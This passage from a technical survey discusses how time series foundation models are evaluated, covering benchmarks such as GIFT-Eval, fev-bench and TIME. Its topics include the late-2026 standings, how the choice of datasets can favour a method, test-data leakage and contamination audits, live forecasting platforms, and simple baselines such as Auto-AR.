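The other widely used leaderboard, *fev-bench*, has more of what businesses forecast. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), most of them then at Amazon, assembled 100 tasks from 96 datasets, including 26 on energy, 20 on retail and 20 on cloud computing. In 46 tasks, the model can use covariates such as promotions or weather. GIFT-Eval has few covariates, and model developers often ignore them. Shchur and colleagues also avoided repeating a dataset with several horizons and chose horizons that someone would plausibly need, such as 168 hours for hourly energy demand.

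The benchmark excludes data sampled more often than once a minute, because such data, including industrial sensor readings, is usually used for anomaly detection and classification. This is defensible for a forecasting benchmark, but it leaves out much of the data that factories record.

For forecasts with a range, fev-bench uses the scaled quantile loss. This is the CRPS penalty with MASE's denominator, so each series is scaled separately. The headline number is the skill score:

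skill = 1 − exp( (1/100) × Σ log(model's error / seasonal naive's error) )

The skill score is one minus the kind of average that GIFT-Eval reports, with each ratio limited to between 0.01 and 100 so that a single extreme result can't dominate. Higher is better, and seasonal naive scores zero. The two invented tasks above would give a skill score of 23%.

fev-bench also reports a win rate, the share of contests a model wins when the board pits it against every other model on every task. This depends on who else has entered. In the original paper, Chronos-2 had a skill score of 47.3% and a win rate of 91%. By September 2026 its skill score was still 47.3%, but stronger competition had cut its win rate to 81%.

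To check whether one model's lead over another could be due to chance, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random from their 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the win rate. They do this a thousand times. If the middle 95% of the win rates includes 50%, a slightly different choice of tasks could have reversed the order. They also gave every field equal weight and the ranking hardly changed, which is reassuring because so many of the tasks come from energy and retail.

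### The standings in late 2026

The table gives scores for some of the main models. Most of the scores come from the comparison that Meyer and colleagues published with their t0 models in September. Those for Tafsut, a model from Huawei and the French graduate school EURECOM, are from November and come from *TAFSUT* (Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill | Source |
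|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.456 | 0.667 | 48.7% | Meyer and colleagues |
| Tafsut | 0.461 | 0.669 | 47.8% | Si Salem and colleagues |
| t0-beta | 0.474 | 0.687 | 46.7% | Meyer and colleagues |
| Toto 2.0 (2.5B) | 0.476 | 0.696 | 44.4% | Meyer and colleagues |
| TiRex-2 | 0.478 | 0.697 | 45.5% | Meyer and colleagues |
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 | 0.698 | 47.3% | Meyer and colleagues |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.516 | 0.728 | 39.3% | Meyer and colleagues |
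| Seasonal naive | 1 | 1 | 0% | by definition |

TimesFM-3's lead lasted about a month. On 15 October Mistral reported that the largest Timestral model ranked first among pretrained zero-shot models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, a third benchmark with newer data. According to the technical report, *Timestral* (2026), the 123-million-parameter version came second on every measure.

By November, fev-bench had several more entries, including TimeH2O-v1, ChakraTS, ci-proto and t0-gamma. Tafsut's skill score of 47.8% would have ranked second in the September comparison, but in November it ranked eighth of the 24 models with published weights.

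Scores this close may not show which model is better. TiRex-2's CRPS on GIFT-Eval is 3% lower than that of t0-alpha, the smaller t0 model. But when Meyer and colleagues compared the two task by task, t0-alpha won 45% of the time, with a 95% interval of 35% to 56%, so the result is compatible with a tie. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, since many tasks share a dataset.

A small gap can also be consistent. TimesFM-3's average error on fev-bench is only about 2% lower than Tafsut's, but it did better on 69% of the tasks. Someone choosing between two models should look at both the average error, which shows the size of the gain, and the win rate, which shows how consistent the gain is across tasks.

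Whether a model ranks first also depends on which entries people count. The full leaderboards include fine-tuned models, combinations of several models, and automated agents that pick a forecaster for each task. Mistral compared Timestral with 83 pretrained zero-shot entries on GIFT-Eval. Si Salem and colleagues counted 28, because they kept only models with published weights and one entry per release. The TiRex-2 and Tafsut entries also use separately trained networks on the two leaderboards.

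### What a MASE of 0.667 establishes

TimesFM-3's score means that its typical error on GIFT-Eval is a third smaller than seasonal naive's. If a forecast that copies yesterday's demand is off by 3 megawatts, a model that matched this average improvement would be off by 2, and a grid operator whose current system is off by 2 would gain no accuracy by switching to it.

A one-third improvement over seasonal naive is less impressive when seasonal naive forecasts poorly. On series with a trend and no strong cycle, it can do worse than a straight line. In one group in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, the drift method, which extends the line between the first and last values of the history, has an error 20% below seasonal naive's. TimesFM-3's error in that group is 40% lower than seasonal naive's but only 26% lower than drift's.

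For the first test of a BERT moment, the important comparison is with models trained on the task, and fev-bench includes some. By MASE, Chronos-2's error is 35.5% below seasonal naive's, close to TimesFM-3's one-third reduction on GIFT-Eval. The error of CatBoost, which builds decision trees from each task's own data, is 23.7% below seasonal naive's. Chronos-2's error is therefore about 15% smaller than CatBoost's (0.645 / 0.763 ≈ 0.845). That is less than half its gain over seasonal naive, but still a very good result for a model with no training on the task.

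The gap is larger for forecasts with a range. Among the trained models that Shchur and colleagues list, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a neural network, has the highest skill on that measure, at 32.2%. A combination of statistical methods scored 20.7%. TimesFM-3 scored 48.7%, which means its error was 24% lower than TFT's and 35% lower than the statistical combination's.

On GIFT-Eval the lead can look enormous. Chen and Wang took the following scores from the board's files in July 2026, using the CRPS measure:

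- Auto-ARIMA, a classical statistical method: 0.912
- DeepAR, a trained neural network: 0.853
- DLinear, a trained linear model: 0.846
- N-BEATS, a trained neural network: 0.816
- Chronos-2: 0.485

Chronos-2 has 41% less error than the best of the older methods on this list, but there are three reasons to discount that figure. When a statistical method ran out of time, Aksu and colleagues substituted the seasonal naive result, and the files don't show how often this happened. When they couldn't easily make a trained network output a range, they scored its single value, which CRPS penalises. Most important, the list leaves out the two strongest trained networks in the original GIFT-Eval paper, TFT and PatchTST (a transformer that reads series in patches).

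### Progress since 2024

Those two networks are a much better baseline, and the first TSFMs did not clearly beat them. Aksu and colleagues tuned each trained network extensively before comparing it with the foundation models available at the time. At short horizons, the best Chronos model had a CRPS of 0.586, ahead of PatchTST at 0.628. At medium horizons, PatchTST led with 0.519, against 0.625 for the best foundation model, the largest Moirai. PatchTST also led at long horizons, 0.437 to 0.501. Aksu and colleagues attribute the weak long-horizon forecasts of Chronos and TimesFM to a build-up of errors that newer designs largely avoid.

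The foundation models did particularly poorly on cloud computing data. PatchTST scored 0.518 there (lower is better), while none of the foundation models scored below 0.72. The pretraining data for several of them included some of the benchmark's data, which should have helped.

Weighting PatchTST's three scores by the number of tasks at each horizon gives roughly 0.56 overall. TimesFM-3's 0.456 is almost a fifth lower, which is in line with the 24% lead over TFT on fev-bench. Two years ago, TSFMs beat good trained networks in some comparisons and lost in others. Now they beat them by about a fifth on public data, so arguments against TSFMs that rest on the 2024 results are out of date. The size of the lead still depends on how well tuned the trained models are.

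Progress has been fast among the TSFMs too. When Salesforce released Moirai 2.0, the GIFT-Eval board had 27 submissions, and the model ranked first by MASE among those that had not trained on test data. In Meyer and colleagues' comparison, it ranks 14th of 18. Neither Salesforce nor Amazon leads the board that its own researchers created, which should ease some worries that companies' benchmarks favor their own models.

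### How the choice of datasets can make a winner

Before large fixed leaderboards existed, researchers usually tested a new method on three to six datasets of their own choosing. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much this choice can favor a method. They ran 13 methods, seven classical and six neural, on 13 well-known datasets, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best.

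Choosing which four datasets to report could make six of the 13 methods (46%) look like the best, and ten (77%) look like one of the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still make the top three. Informer, a transformer for long series, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a selection of five datasets could put it first overall.

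None of the 13 methods was a TSFM, so the percentages don't carry over directly, but TSFMs face the same problem because it comes from how much rankings vary between datasets. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench make this kind of selection much harder because each has about a hundred fixed tasks, and nobody can quietly drop the ones on which a model did badly. Model makers can still choose which leaderboard to advertise and which rivals to count, and they can tune their models to the leaderboard. Si Salem and colleagues report using samples of both benchmarks' forecast windows while they developed Tafsut.

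This matters to a company even if nobody cheats. A manufacturer that forecasts demand for its products, the load on its power supply and the wear on two kinds of machine has, in effect, four datasets. Roque and colleagues found that nearly half of the methods they tested came first on at least one set of four datasets. The model at the top of a public leaderboard is sensible to try first, but it could easily finish third or fourth on the manufacturer's own data.

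## How to check that the test data were really unseen

All of these scores are reliable only if the test data were new to the model. That is hard to guarantee because developers build pretraining collections from the same public archives that benchmark designers use. If a model has trained on the values it must forecast, its score partly measures memorization and is a poor guide to its accuracy on future data.

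*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that information about the test data can leak into training. In direct leakage, the training data included the test series itself. In indirect leakage, the training data included a different series that was correlated with the test series over the same period.

Using private data protects a company's backtest only against direct leakage, because the model may have trained on public data that reflect the same events. Suppose the town in the grid example keeps its demand records private, but a neighboring town publishes its own and a model trains on them. If a heat wave raised demand in both towns last July, a model tested on the first town's July may have already learned the surge from the neighbor's data. It would not have this advantage in real use, because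 next July's demand data don't exist yet. A backtest on a company's private 2020 sales has the same problem, because the pandemic shows up in thousands of public series from that year.

### Tracing the datasets

The obvious check is to look up what each model trained on. Meyer and colleagues did this for 22 models published at leading machine learning venues up to January 2026. They found 401 datasets. Each team had assembled its own mixture, and the field had not reserved any dataset for testing. Only 6% of the 401, or about 24 datasets, had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. Someone comparing just two or three of the models has more datasets to choose from, because the 6% counts only those that none of the 22 trained on.

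Researchers often test one model on data that was used to pretrain another. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that the Chronos and TimesFM papers use for zero-shot testing.

Dataset names don't reliably show whether two datasets overlap. The dataset called Elecdemand is part of the Australian electricity demand dataset with every value divided by 1,000. Because most TSFMs rescale their input, the network receives practically the same numbers from both. Two archives each hold a 2015 ride-share dataset and cite the same source, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips.

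The Solar dataset has the most tangled history:

- The Chronos team took solar power data for all US states from the original provider and pretrained on it at five-minute and hourly intervals.
- A separate repository, LSTNet, copied only Alabama. The GIFT-Eval team took Alabama from there and made it a test set at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals.
- The Monash archive also holds Alabama, at ten-minute and weekly intervals. The developers of Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixers pretrained on that copy.
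- Sundial's developers stated that they had removed overlaps with GIFT-Eval, but didn't list what they removed.
- The TiRex and Toto teams noticed the problem and dropped the dataset as a precaution. The TiRex team noted how difficult it is to verify that the copies are identical.

Developers disagree about whether the same data at another sampling frequency counts as new. Meyer and colleagues argue that it doesn't, and they are surely right in a case like this one, where each hourly total is the sum of twelve five-minute readings taken under the same clouds.

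Tracing depends on honest and complete documentation. *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that every zero-shot score should come with the origin of the pretraining data. It also calls on developers to disclose any series that the system looks up at prediction time, since a model can find a near-copy of the answer there without having trained on it.

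### What a direct leak is worth

Some reported effects are very large. In one benchmark, the organizers unintentionally tested models on three datasets that some of them had trained on. Meyer and colleagues put the leaking models' advantage on those datasets at 47% to 184% in squared error, compared with 0.3% to 14% for the best foundation model on the clean ones. (An error can't fall by 184%, so the figures presumably show how much higher the rivals' errors were.)

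The GIFT-Eval team also compared two versions of Moirai, one of which had trained on a small part of the test data. According to the Paderborn group's summary, that version's percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long. It was 4 points lower for the smallest model and 34 for the largest. These averages need some caution because the two versions' training collections also differed in other ways, and because the summary table repeats six pairs of figures under two different datasets, which looks like a copying error.

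A more careful study of a different model, Chronos, found little or no effect. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) used daily rainfall from US weather stations. They matched 299 stretches of 576 days, value by value, to the files released as Chronos's training data, and compared them with 300 stretches from the same years and national network, at gauges not in those files. If training on the test data helped, Chronos should have forecast the first group better, but all four versions they tested did slightly worse on it.

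Those gauges were harder to forecast for every model, including five that had apparently never trained on them. After adjusting for this difficulty and allowing for chance, Yang and colleagues conclude that the leak could have improved Chronos's score by at most 5% to 6%, measured on the loss Chronos was trained to minimize. This limit is less precise than it sounds, because the study could reliably detect only a true effect of 11.5% or more.

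A second experiment suggests why the effect is so small. The group added copies of rainfall records to a training set, continued training six models on it, and counted how many exposures to a record each model needed before it forecast that record unusually well. The count ranged from 8 to 80, depending on the model. The group estimates that Chronos, in its original training, encountered each day of these records about once, and almost never the same 576-day stretch.

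TimesFM retained more, showing signs of memory after 10 exposures to exact copies and also benefiting from near-copies and from blends of a record with other series. The smallest Moirai showed no signs of memory after 320 exposures, which fits its small gain in the earlier comparison. The largest couldn't be trained stably enough to test. The harm from a leak may therefore depend on the model. Finding a test dataset in a model's training data is a reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't show whether or by how much the leak raised it.

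### Two experiments on indirect leakage

In a 2024 experiment reported by Meyer and colleagues, Rodrigo and Ortiz used passenger numbers from Madrid's metro, buses, roads and trains. They withheld the metro series and trained two versions of a model on the others. The proper version's training data stopped before the metro test period began, while the leaky version's ran to the end of it. Neither version trained on any metro data, but the leaky one's average error on the metro was 43% lower (248, compared with 439).

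This was close to an ideal case for leakage, since nearly every training series moved closely with the metro. A foundation model's training data contain millions of unrelated series, which might weaken the effect.

Meyer and colleagues used the stock-market crash of early 2020 to test a case in which a smaller share of the training data was related to the test data. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 484 series, seven of which were stock indices such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei. In one version the stock data ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Both versions then forecast the S&P 500, which neither had seen in training.

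Up to 1 May 2020, the average error was about 217 points without the leak and 190 with it, a difference of 12%. The version with the leak did better in eight of ten training runs. After 1 May, the average errors were nearly equal, at about 108 and 109 points. The overlapping stock values made up less than 1% of the training data, so mixing leaked values with much more data isn't enough to remove their effect.

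It is less clear that the model had learned this particular crash. The clean version's stock data began in 2015, so it had never trained on a fall of that size. Some of the leaky version's advantage may come from having seen any crash, which is legitimate knowledge. Training the clean version on the 2008 crash would have told the two explanations apart. The researchers also tuned the leaky version's settings on stock data from late 2020 and the clean version's on data from late 2019.

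Neither experiment used a full-size foundation model. Meyer and colleagues expect such models to be more susceptible because they can memorize subtler patterns and are more likely to have trained on data correlated with the test data. But each series is a far smaller part of their training, and Yang's results suggest that a model often needs many exposures. The two experiments show that indirect leakage can happen, but not how much, if at all, it raised TimesFM-3's score.

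### Auditing a finished model

If developers don't document their training data, an outsider can still look for traces in the model. A low error is poor evidence of leakage, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast without having seen it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, look instead at how easily the model adapts. They fine-tune it briefly on the suspect dataset and calculate

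adaptation efficiency = relative fall in error / distance the weights moved

If the model has already learned the dataset, its error should fall quickly while its weights hardly change. An easy dataset produces the same pattern, so the auditors run the same test on four reference forecasters that have never been pretrained on time series. A simple statistical classifier then uses the differences between the model and the references to estimate the probability of contamination. To avoid false positives, they set the threshold high enough that no dataset in a validation group known to be clean is flagged.

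Li and colleagues tried this on six models and 137 datasets, checking the results against the developers' documentation. Their best version had a balanced accuracy of 60%, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 0.125 on a correlation scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). This was better than the ten methods they adapted from language models, but still very weak.

The audit then cleared TIME, a newer benchmark, in 97.3% of 300 checks. This is weak evidence that TIME is clean, because a detector that rarely flags anything will clear most contaminated datasets too. If the detector clears 97% of clean datasets, a balanced accuracy of 60% implies that it catches only about a quarter of the contaminated ones. For now, an audit like this can add to suspicion about a benchmark but can't certify that it is clean.

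### Using datasets that nobody has trained on

The better argument for TIME is that earlier benchmarks had never or rarely used its data. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 such datasets from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and forecasting competitions. They screened out series that were nearly constant or pure noise, and built 98 forecasting tasks with horizons chosen to suit each application. They disclose that two of them work at Datadog, whose Toto model is among the 12 they tested.

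TIME's rankings look much like those of the older leaderboards. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chronos-2 ranks first on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME among the models compared, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. If these models ranked high mainly because they had memorized test sets, the order should have changed on fresh datasets.

However, once a fresh dataset is public, developers can train later models on it, deliberately or by accident. It can also cover the same period as other series in the models' training data, so it does not protect against indirect leakage.

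Meyer and colleagues therefore propose a strict rule that the test data must be later than the training data of every model compared. If the newest training value in any of the models is from June, the test must start in July or later. The start date moves later when a model with more recent training data is added. This prevents both kinds of leakage and lets developers train on any data they like.

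A change in a model's score between data from before and after its release is weak evidence about leakage, because the newer data may be easier or harder to forecast. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall after June 2024 was easier for Chronos to forecast than rainfall from 2010–2014, even at the same group of gauges that Chronos had never trained on, because the weather records had changed in character. It is more informative to test several methods on the same new data and see whether the gap between them differs from the gap on older data.

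### Filing forecasts before the outcome exists

Even when a test uses recent data, readers have to trust the researchers, because they already have the actual values when they run the models. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* is careful about this.

A 2026 study forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic market zones and distinguishes two kinds of test. The first uses hours after the models' release, but the researchers ran the forecasts when the outcomes were already known. In the second, a scheduled job records each 96-hour forecast while most of those hours are still in the future.

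Several public platforms now work only in the second way. *TS-Arena* (2025) covers 186 energy series and had scored 3.9 million forecast values in more than 5,000 rounds when its makers described it. *Impermanent* (2026) uses activity on the software site GitHub, such as new issues and code changes. LiveHouse-TS has the widest range, with 17 datasets from 11 fields, and it works as follows:

1. A program collects new values from public sources, such as weather stations, river gauges and a Bitcoin exchange.
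2. It gives every model the same history, restricted to values that were already public at that moment. A measurement from noon that the source released at three o'clock can't enter a forecast made at one.
3. The models file their forecasts.
4. The program scores them when the outcomes arrive.
5. A model that joins later gets no scores for earlier rounds, because its developers could have seen the answers.

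Wen and colleagues report results for one month, from 1 June to 1 July 2026. They tested eight pretrained models and four classical baselines (seasonal naive, a moving average, ARIMA and exponential smoothing) on the ten datasets with reliable data. They conclude that pretrained models forecast the real future well and that the live rankings differ sharply from those on static benchmarks.

The evidence for the reshuffle is shaky. By CRPS, Moirai 2.0 came first with an average rank of 2.3 out of 12, while Chronos-2 averaged 7.3 and TimesFM-2.5 averaged 9.2, behind ARIMA. But some of the detailed scores are strange. For temperature at San Francisco's airport, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and all four classical methods have a CRPS between 0.30 and 0.50, while the other five models are between 0.02 and 0.04. Yet all eight pretrained models have similar percentage errors on their single-value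 forecasts, from 3% to 5%.

The tenfold gap seems more likely to come from the program scoring the two groups on different scales or in different rounds than from bad uncertainty estimates. Bad estimates could in principle cause a gap that large, but it would be odd for seven such different methods to fail by the same amount. Wen and colleagues don't explain the gap.

The paper's appendix supports the second explanation. When it compares each pair of models only on rounds that both completed, the familiar order returns, with Chronos-2 winning 67.1% of its comparisons, TiRex 66.8% and TimesFM-2.5 60.9%. In four weekly rankings, the lead moved among these three models and TabPFN-TS. Live positions therefore change from week to week, but the data don't show that the leaders of the static boards do far worse in live use.

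### How much of the lead survives

The claim that pretrained models forecast the future well holds up better. The safest way to check it is to compare only the seven methods whose scores look comparable. The table gives Wen and colleagues' figures for the root mean squared error of these methods, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. "Best classical" is the best of the four baselines on each series.

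| Series | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 | Best classical | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price | 484 | 485 | 543 | 847 |
| Fine particles in Shanghai's air | 11.4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| Earthquakes worldwide | 2.83 | 2.81 | 3.18 | 3.98 |
| Flow of the Potomac river | 19.7 | 17.5 | 23.9 | 28.2 |
| Water level at San Francisco | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Wave height at a buoy | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
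| Shanghai temperature (NASA) | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Shanghai temperature (Open-Meteo) | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Temperature at San Francisco airport | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.33 |
| Views of a Wikipedia article | 8.4 | 8.7 | 26.9 | 54.0 |

If we average the ratios as GIFT-Eval does, Chronos-2's error is 40% below seasonal naive's and TimesFM-2.5's is 43% below. On fev-bench, Chronos-2's lead over seasonal naive was 35.5%. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the error measures differ, but there is no sign that the lead shrinks when the models forecast values that don't exist yet.

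The two models' errors are 25% and 29% lower than those of the best classical method for each series, and both models beat it on eight of the ten series. This comparison is demanding because nobody knows in advance which classical method will be best. But much of the gain comes from the tide and the Wikipedia article. Without them, the lead falls to 10% for Chronos-2 and 13% for TimesFM-2.5. With ten series and one month of data, the true figure could easily lie anywhere in that range.

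The models also tended to make the same mistakes. When the Potomac fell quickly, every model that Wen and colleagues plotted forecast values that were too high, and several underestimated a sharp rise in Shanghai's air pollution. If a company runs three of these models and they agree, that is only weak evidence that the forecast is right.

Models pretrained without public data provide separate evidence that the lead is real. Timestral and the base versions of Toto 2.0 could not have memorized the public test sets in pretraining, yet both reached the top of public leaderboards at release. Their developers could still have tuned them to the benchmarks, but that would probably give a smaller advantage than training on the test data.

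Most of the foundation models' lead over classical methods on public benchmarks therefore appears to be genuine. Their lead of about a fifth over well-tuned neural networks is less certain, because none of the baselines in LiveHouse-TS is a neural network trained on the target series.

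## Which simpler models to compare against

The size of a pretrained model's lead depends on the models it is compared against. Several of the best-known conclusions about TSFMs, for and against, depend mainly on which simpler models the researchers ran and how much effort they put into them.

### What each rival does well

ARIMA and exponential smoothing are the standard statistical methods, and both usually fit one series at a time. ARIMA forecasts each value from a weighted sum of the last few values and the last few forecast errors. It often works on differences, meaning the change from each value to the next. Exponential smoothing keeps an estimate of the current level and moves it part of the way toward each new reading:

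new level = α × latest reading + (1 − α) × old level

The town grid's first readings on its three days were 20, 22 and 24 megawatts. With α = 0.5 and a starting level of 20, simple exponential smoothing moves the level to 21 and then 22.5, so the forecast lags behind the rise. Versions that add a trend and a seasonal pattern would get much closer to 26, the next value if the rise continues. These methods need very little data, so they suit a product with three years of monthly sales.

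Linear autoregression ignores past errors and can look much further back:

forecast = c + w₁yₜ₋₁ + w₂yₜ₋₂ + … + w_L yₜ₋L

L is the lookback, the number of past values the model uses. On the grid data, the rule "twice yesterday's value minus the value from the day before" gives 2 × 24 − 22 = 26, so two nonzero weights capture the daily cycle and the rise. Linear models do well on long, regular series, but they can't represent a threshold, such as air conditioning that people switch on only above 25 degrees.

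Gradient-boosted trees handle thresholds easily. Programs such as XGBoost and CatBoost build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The forecaster turns every time step into a table row with recent values, the hour, the weekday and any covariates. Trees work well when outside inputs drive the series, but they extrapolate badly because their outputs are based on values in the training data. If trained on the grid's raw readings, which never exceed 54, they would struggle to forecast 56. Training them on differences between readings largely fixes this.

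Small neural networks such as PatchTST and N-HiTS can learn more complicated patterns, and one network can learn from all of a company's series at once. They need more data and more careful tuning than the other methods.

The newest rivals are models pretrained on tables. TabPFN reads a table in which some rows have known answers and predicts the missing ones without updating its weights. To forecast, TabPFN-TS treats each time step as a row, with calendar features and covariates as columns. Past rows include the measured value, which the model predicts for future rows. The NeurIPS workshop's abstract noted that some tabular models rival TSFMs without being specific to time series, and *TS-ICL* (2026) includes two of them among its baselines. The tabular models' performance challenges the view that forecasting needs its own foundation models, but not the value of pretraining, since they are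 pretrained too.

### Auto-AR and the 2024 result

The best-known case for simple baselines is the study by Xu and colleagues that introduced the "BERT moment" question to forecasting. Their time series method, Auto-AR, is linear autoregression with automatic settings:

1. A statistical test (KPSS) decides whether to work on differences.
2. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes every extra weight, chooses the lookback.
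3. The program fits the weights using all the series in the dataset.

The lookback can reach 512 values, so the largest version has 512 weights and a constant, or 513 parameters.

Earlier researchers found that Auto-ARIMA, the automated version of ARIMA, performed poorly on the same kind of task. But their version looked back at most five steps, and in hourly data the same hour yesterday is 24 steps back and the same hour last week is 168. Most software packages had a similar default limit and ran too slowly for anyone to raise it much. Xu and colleagues dropped ARIMA's error terms and ran the rest on a graphics processor, which made long lookbacks practical.

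The comparison covers seven public datasets with four horizons each. The table gives the average root mean squared error over the 28 tasks and the average rank among 13 entries. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Average error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixer, larger version | 0.538 | 2.2 |
| Tiny Time Mixer, smaller version | 0.543 | 2.9 |
| S²IP-LLM | 0.545 | 3.5 |
| MOMENT | 0.550 | 5.1 |
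| **Auto-AR** | **0.551** | **5.5** |
| GPT4TS | 0.555 | 6.7 |
| Autoregression, long lookback, untuned | 0.556 | 6.6 |
| DLinear (trained linear model) | 0.567 | 8.1 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | 0.574 | 7.4 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.896 | 12.8 |

Xu and colleagues wrote in their introduction that Auto-AR "matches or outperforms every open-source" time series foundation model, but in their own table three pretrained models have a lower average error and a better average rank, and the better version of Tiny Time Mixer, a small pretrained network from IBM, leads Auto-AR by 2.4%. Auto-AR comes first on only one summary measure, the median improvement over Auto-ARIMA, where it ties with the smaller version of Tiny Time Mixer. The results section more accurately describes Tiny Time Mixer as marginally ahead.

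Pretraining gave at most a 2.4% improvement over a model with 513 parameters, and the whole Auto-AR procedure ran 3.5 times faster than fine-tuning any of the pretrained models once. Most developers had fully compared their models with only one linear baseline, DLinear, which even the untuned autoregression beat.

The group also cut the training data to 20%, the setting where pretraining should help most, and only one time series foundation model (TSFM) beat their supervised baseline. For zero-shot forecasting, they fitted a short autoregression to only the 512 values that the pretrained models received as context. At shorter horizons, it was competitive with all of them except Toto, which was then closed. Talwalkar, one of the group, also worked for Datadog, so he had no obvious reason to understate how well TSFMs perform.

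### How well the result has aged

The datasets are the weakest part of the study. They come from a small collection that has been standard for testing long-range forecasts since a 2021 paper on the Informer network. Four of the seven datasets are recordings from two electricity transformers, each sampled both hourly and every 15 minutes. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) complain that researchers compete on this collection for tiny reductions in average error, and ask what has really improved when a model lowers its squared error by 0.003.

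A tie on such data can mean that pretraining doesn't help or that no technique improves the forecasts. Every method in Xu and colleagues' comparison except Auto-ARIMA has an average error between 0.538 and 0.603, so a better model had little room to stand out. But it was fair to use these datasets, because the makers of TSFMs had used them to advertise their models.

The pretrained models were also weak by today's standards. None of the eight in the main comparison is a leading model now, and five were adapted language models, whose text pretraining apparently contributes nothing to forecasting. TimesFM's error was only 4% higher than Auto-AR's, even though Auto-AR was trained on the target data and TimesFM was not.

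A later version of Toto did better on the long-horizon datasets. According to *This Time is Different* (2025), the fine-tuned model came first in 8 of 12 combinations of dataset and error measure and had the lowest average error. It still lost to other trained models on one of the transformer series.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Auto-AR against the models of 2025 or 2026, though it would take few resources and answer the question directly. In the nearest substitute, *TempusBench*, Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 73 datasets that they say are missing from the training collections of open TSFMs. They tuned every method with adjustable settings using the same automatic search. The table shows how often some of the models beat another entry on MASE.

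| Model | Single series | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 75% | 68% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 73% | 65% |
| Chronos-2 | 67% | 79% |
| TabPFN-TS | 63% | 82% |
| N-HiTS (trained network) | 55% | 7% |
| Random forest (trained trees) | 43% | 34% |
| ARIMA | 42% | 57% |
| XGBoost | 37% | not listed |
| Tiny Time Mixer (R2) | 36% | 40% |
| MOMENT, largest | 35% | 38% |
| Prophet (trend, season and holiday model) | 35% | 65% |
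| Seasonal naive | 30% | 32% |

On single series, the four newer pretrained models comfortably beat tuned ARIMA and XGBoost. MOMENT and Tiny Time Mixer, which beat or matched Auto-AR in 2024, fall below ARIMA here. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues' figures for them came from fine-tuned versions, while Goktas and colleagues tuned only the other methods. Adding covariates changes the ranking a lot. TabPFN-TS comes first, and Prophet, a simple model that Facebook released in 2017, does almost as well as TimesFM-2.5.

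These figures need caution. Sundial, a TSFM, wins only 3% of its comparisons on single series, and the Theta method, a respected statistical forecaster, does worse than seasonal naive. N-HiTS falls from 55% to 7% when covariates are added. These results look more like faulty setups than bad models. Eleven of the entries belong to the Chronos family, so a model that beats one of them will often get several wins for much the same achievement. The ARIMA here is a standard library version, the kind that Xu and colleagues found too slow for long lookbacks. The comparison supports the view that pretrained models have pulled ahead since 2024, but it doesn't settle whether a good long-lookback linear model would still keep up.

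### Why three benchmarks seemed to disagree

The mixed evidence in the workshop's abstract came from three benchmarks that tested different things. Results on GIFT-Eval favored TSFMs. On OpenTS, statistical models beat deep learning on single series, and on FoundTS, trained models performed on par with TSFMs.

*TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to counter what it called a bias against traditional methods, and OpenTS is that benchmark's public leaderboard. A largely overlapping group then built a benchmark for foundation models, *FoundTS* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in August 2025 under the new name *TSFM-Bench* (2025). *Position* (2026) counts 21 datasets of related series in it.

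| | GIFT-Eval | OpenTS/TFB | FoundTS/TSFM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 23 datasets, 97 tasks, short to long horizons | 8,068 single series and 25 datasets of related series | Datasets of related series, including the usual long-horizon ones |
| Pretrained models | Yes, with new ones added continually | None in the 2024 study | Models of 2024, some built on language models |
| Trained rivals | Statistical methods and neural networks | Statistical methods, linear regression, trees and neural networks | Seven models, from linear to transformer |
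| Tuning | Networks tuned on the last window before the test | Up to eight settings per method | Best result from two or three context lengths |
| Source | Aksu and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |

The OpenTS study didn't include any TSFMs, so it can't show how they compare with simpler models. Its result against deep learning is also narrower than the workshop's summary suggests. Linear regression was the best method on more of the single series than any other method, but only on 929 of 8,068, or about 12%. On some of the others, its errors were so large that its average MASE on seasonal series was 7.8 billion. The neural network TimesNet had the lowest average MASE, at about 1.47, compared with 1.65 for PatchTST, 1.70 for random forest and 2.01 for ARIMA.

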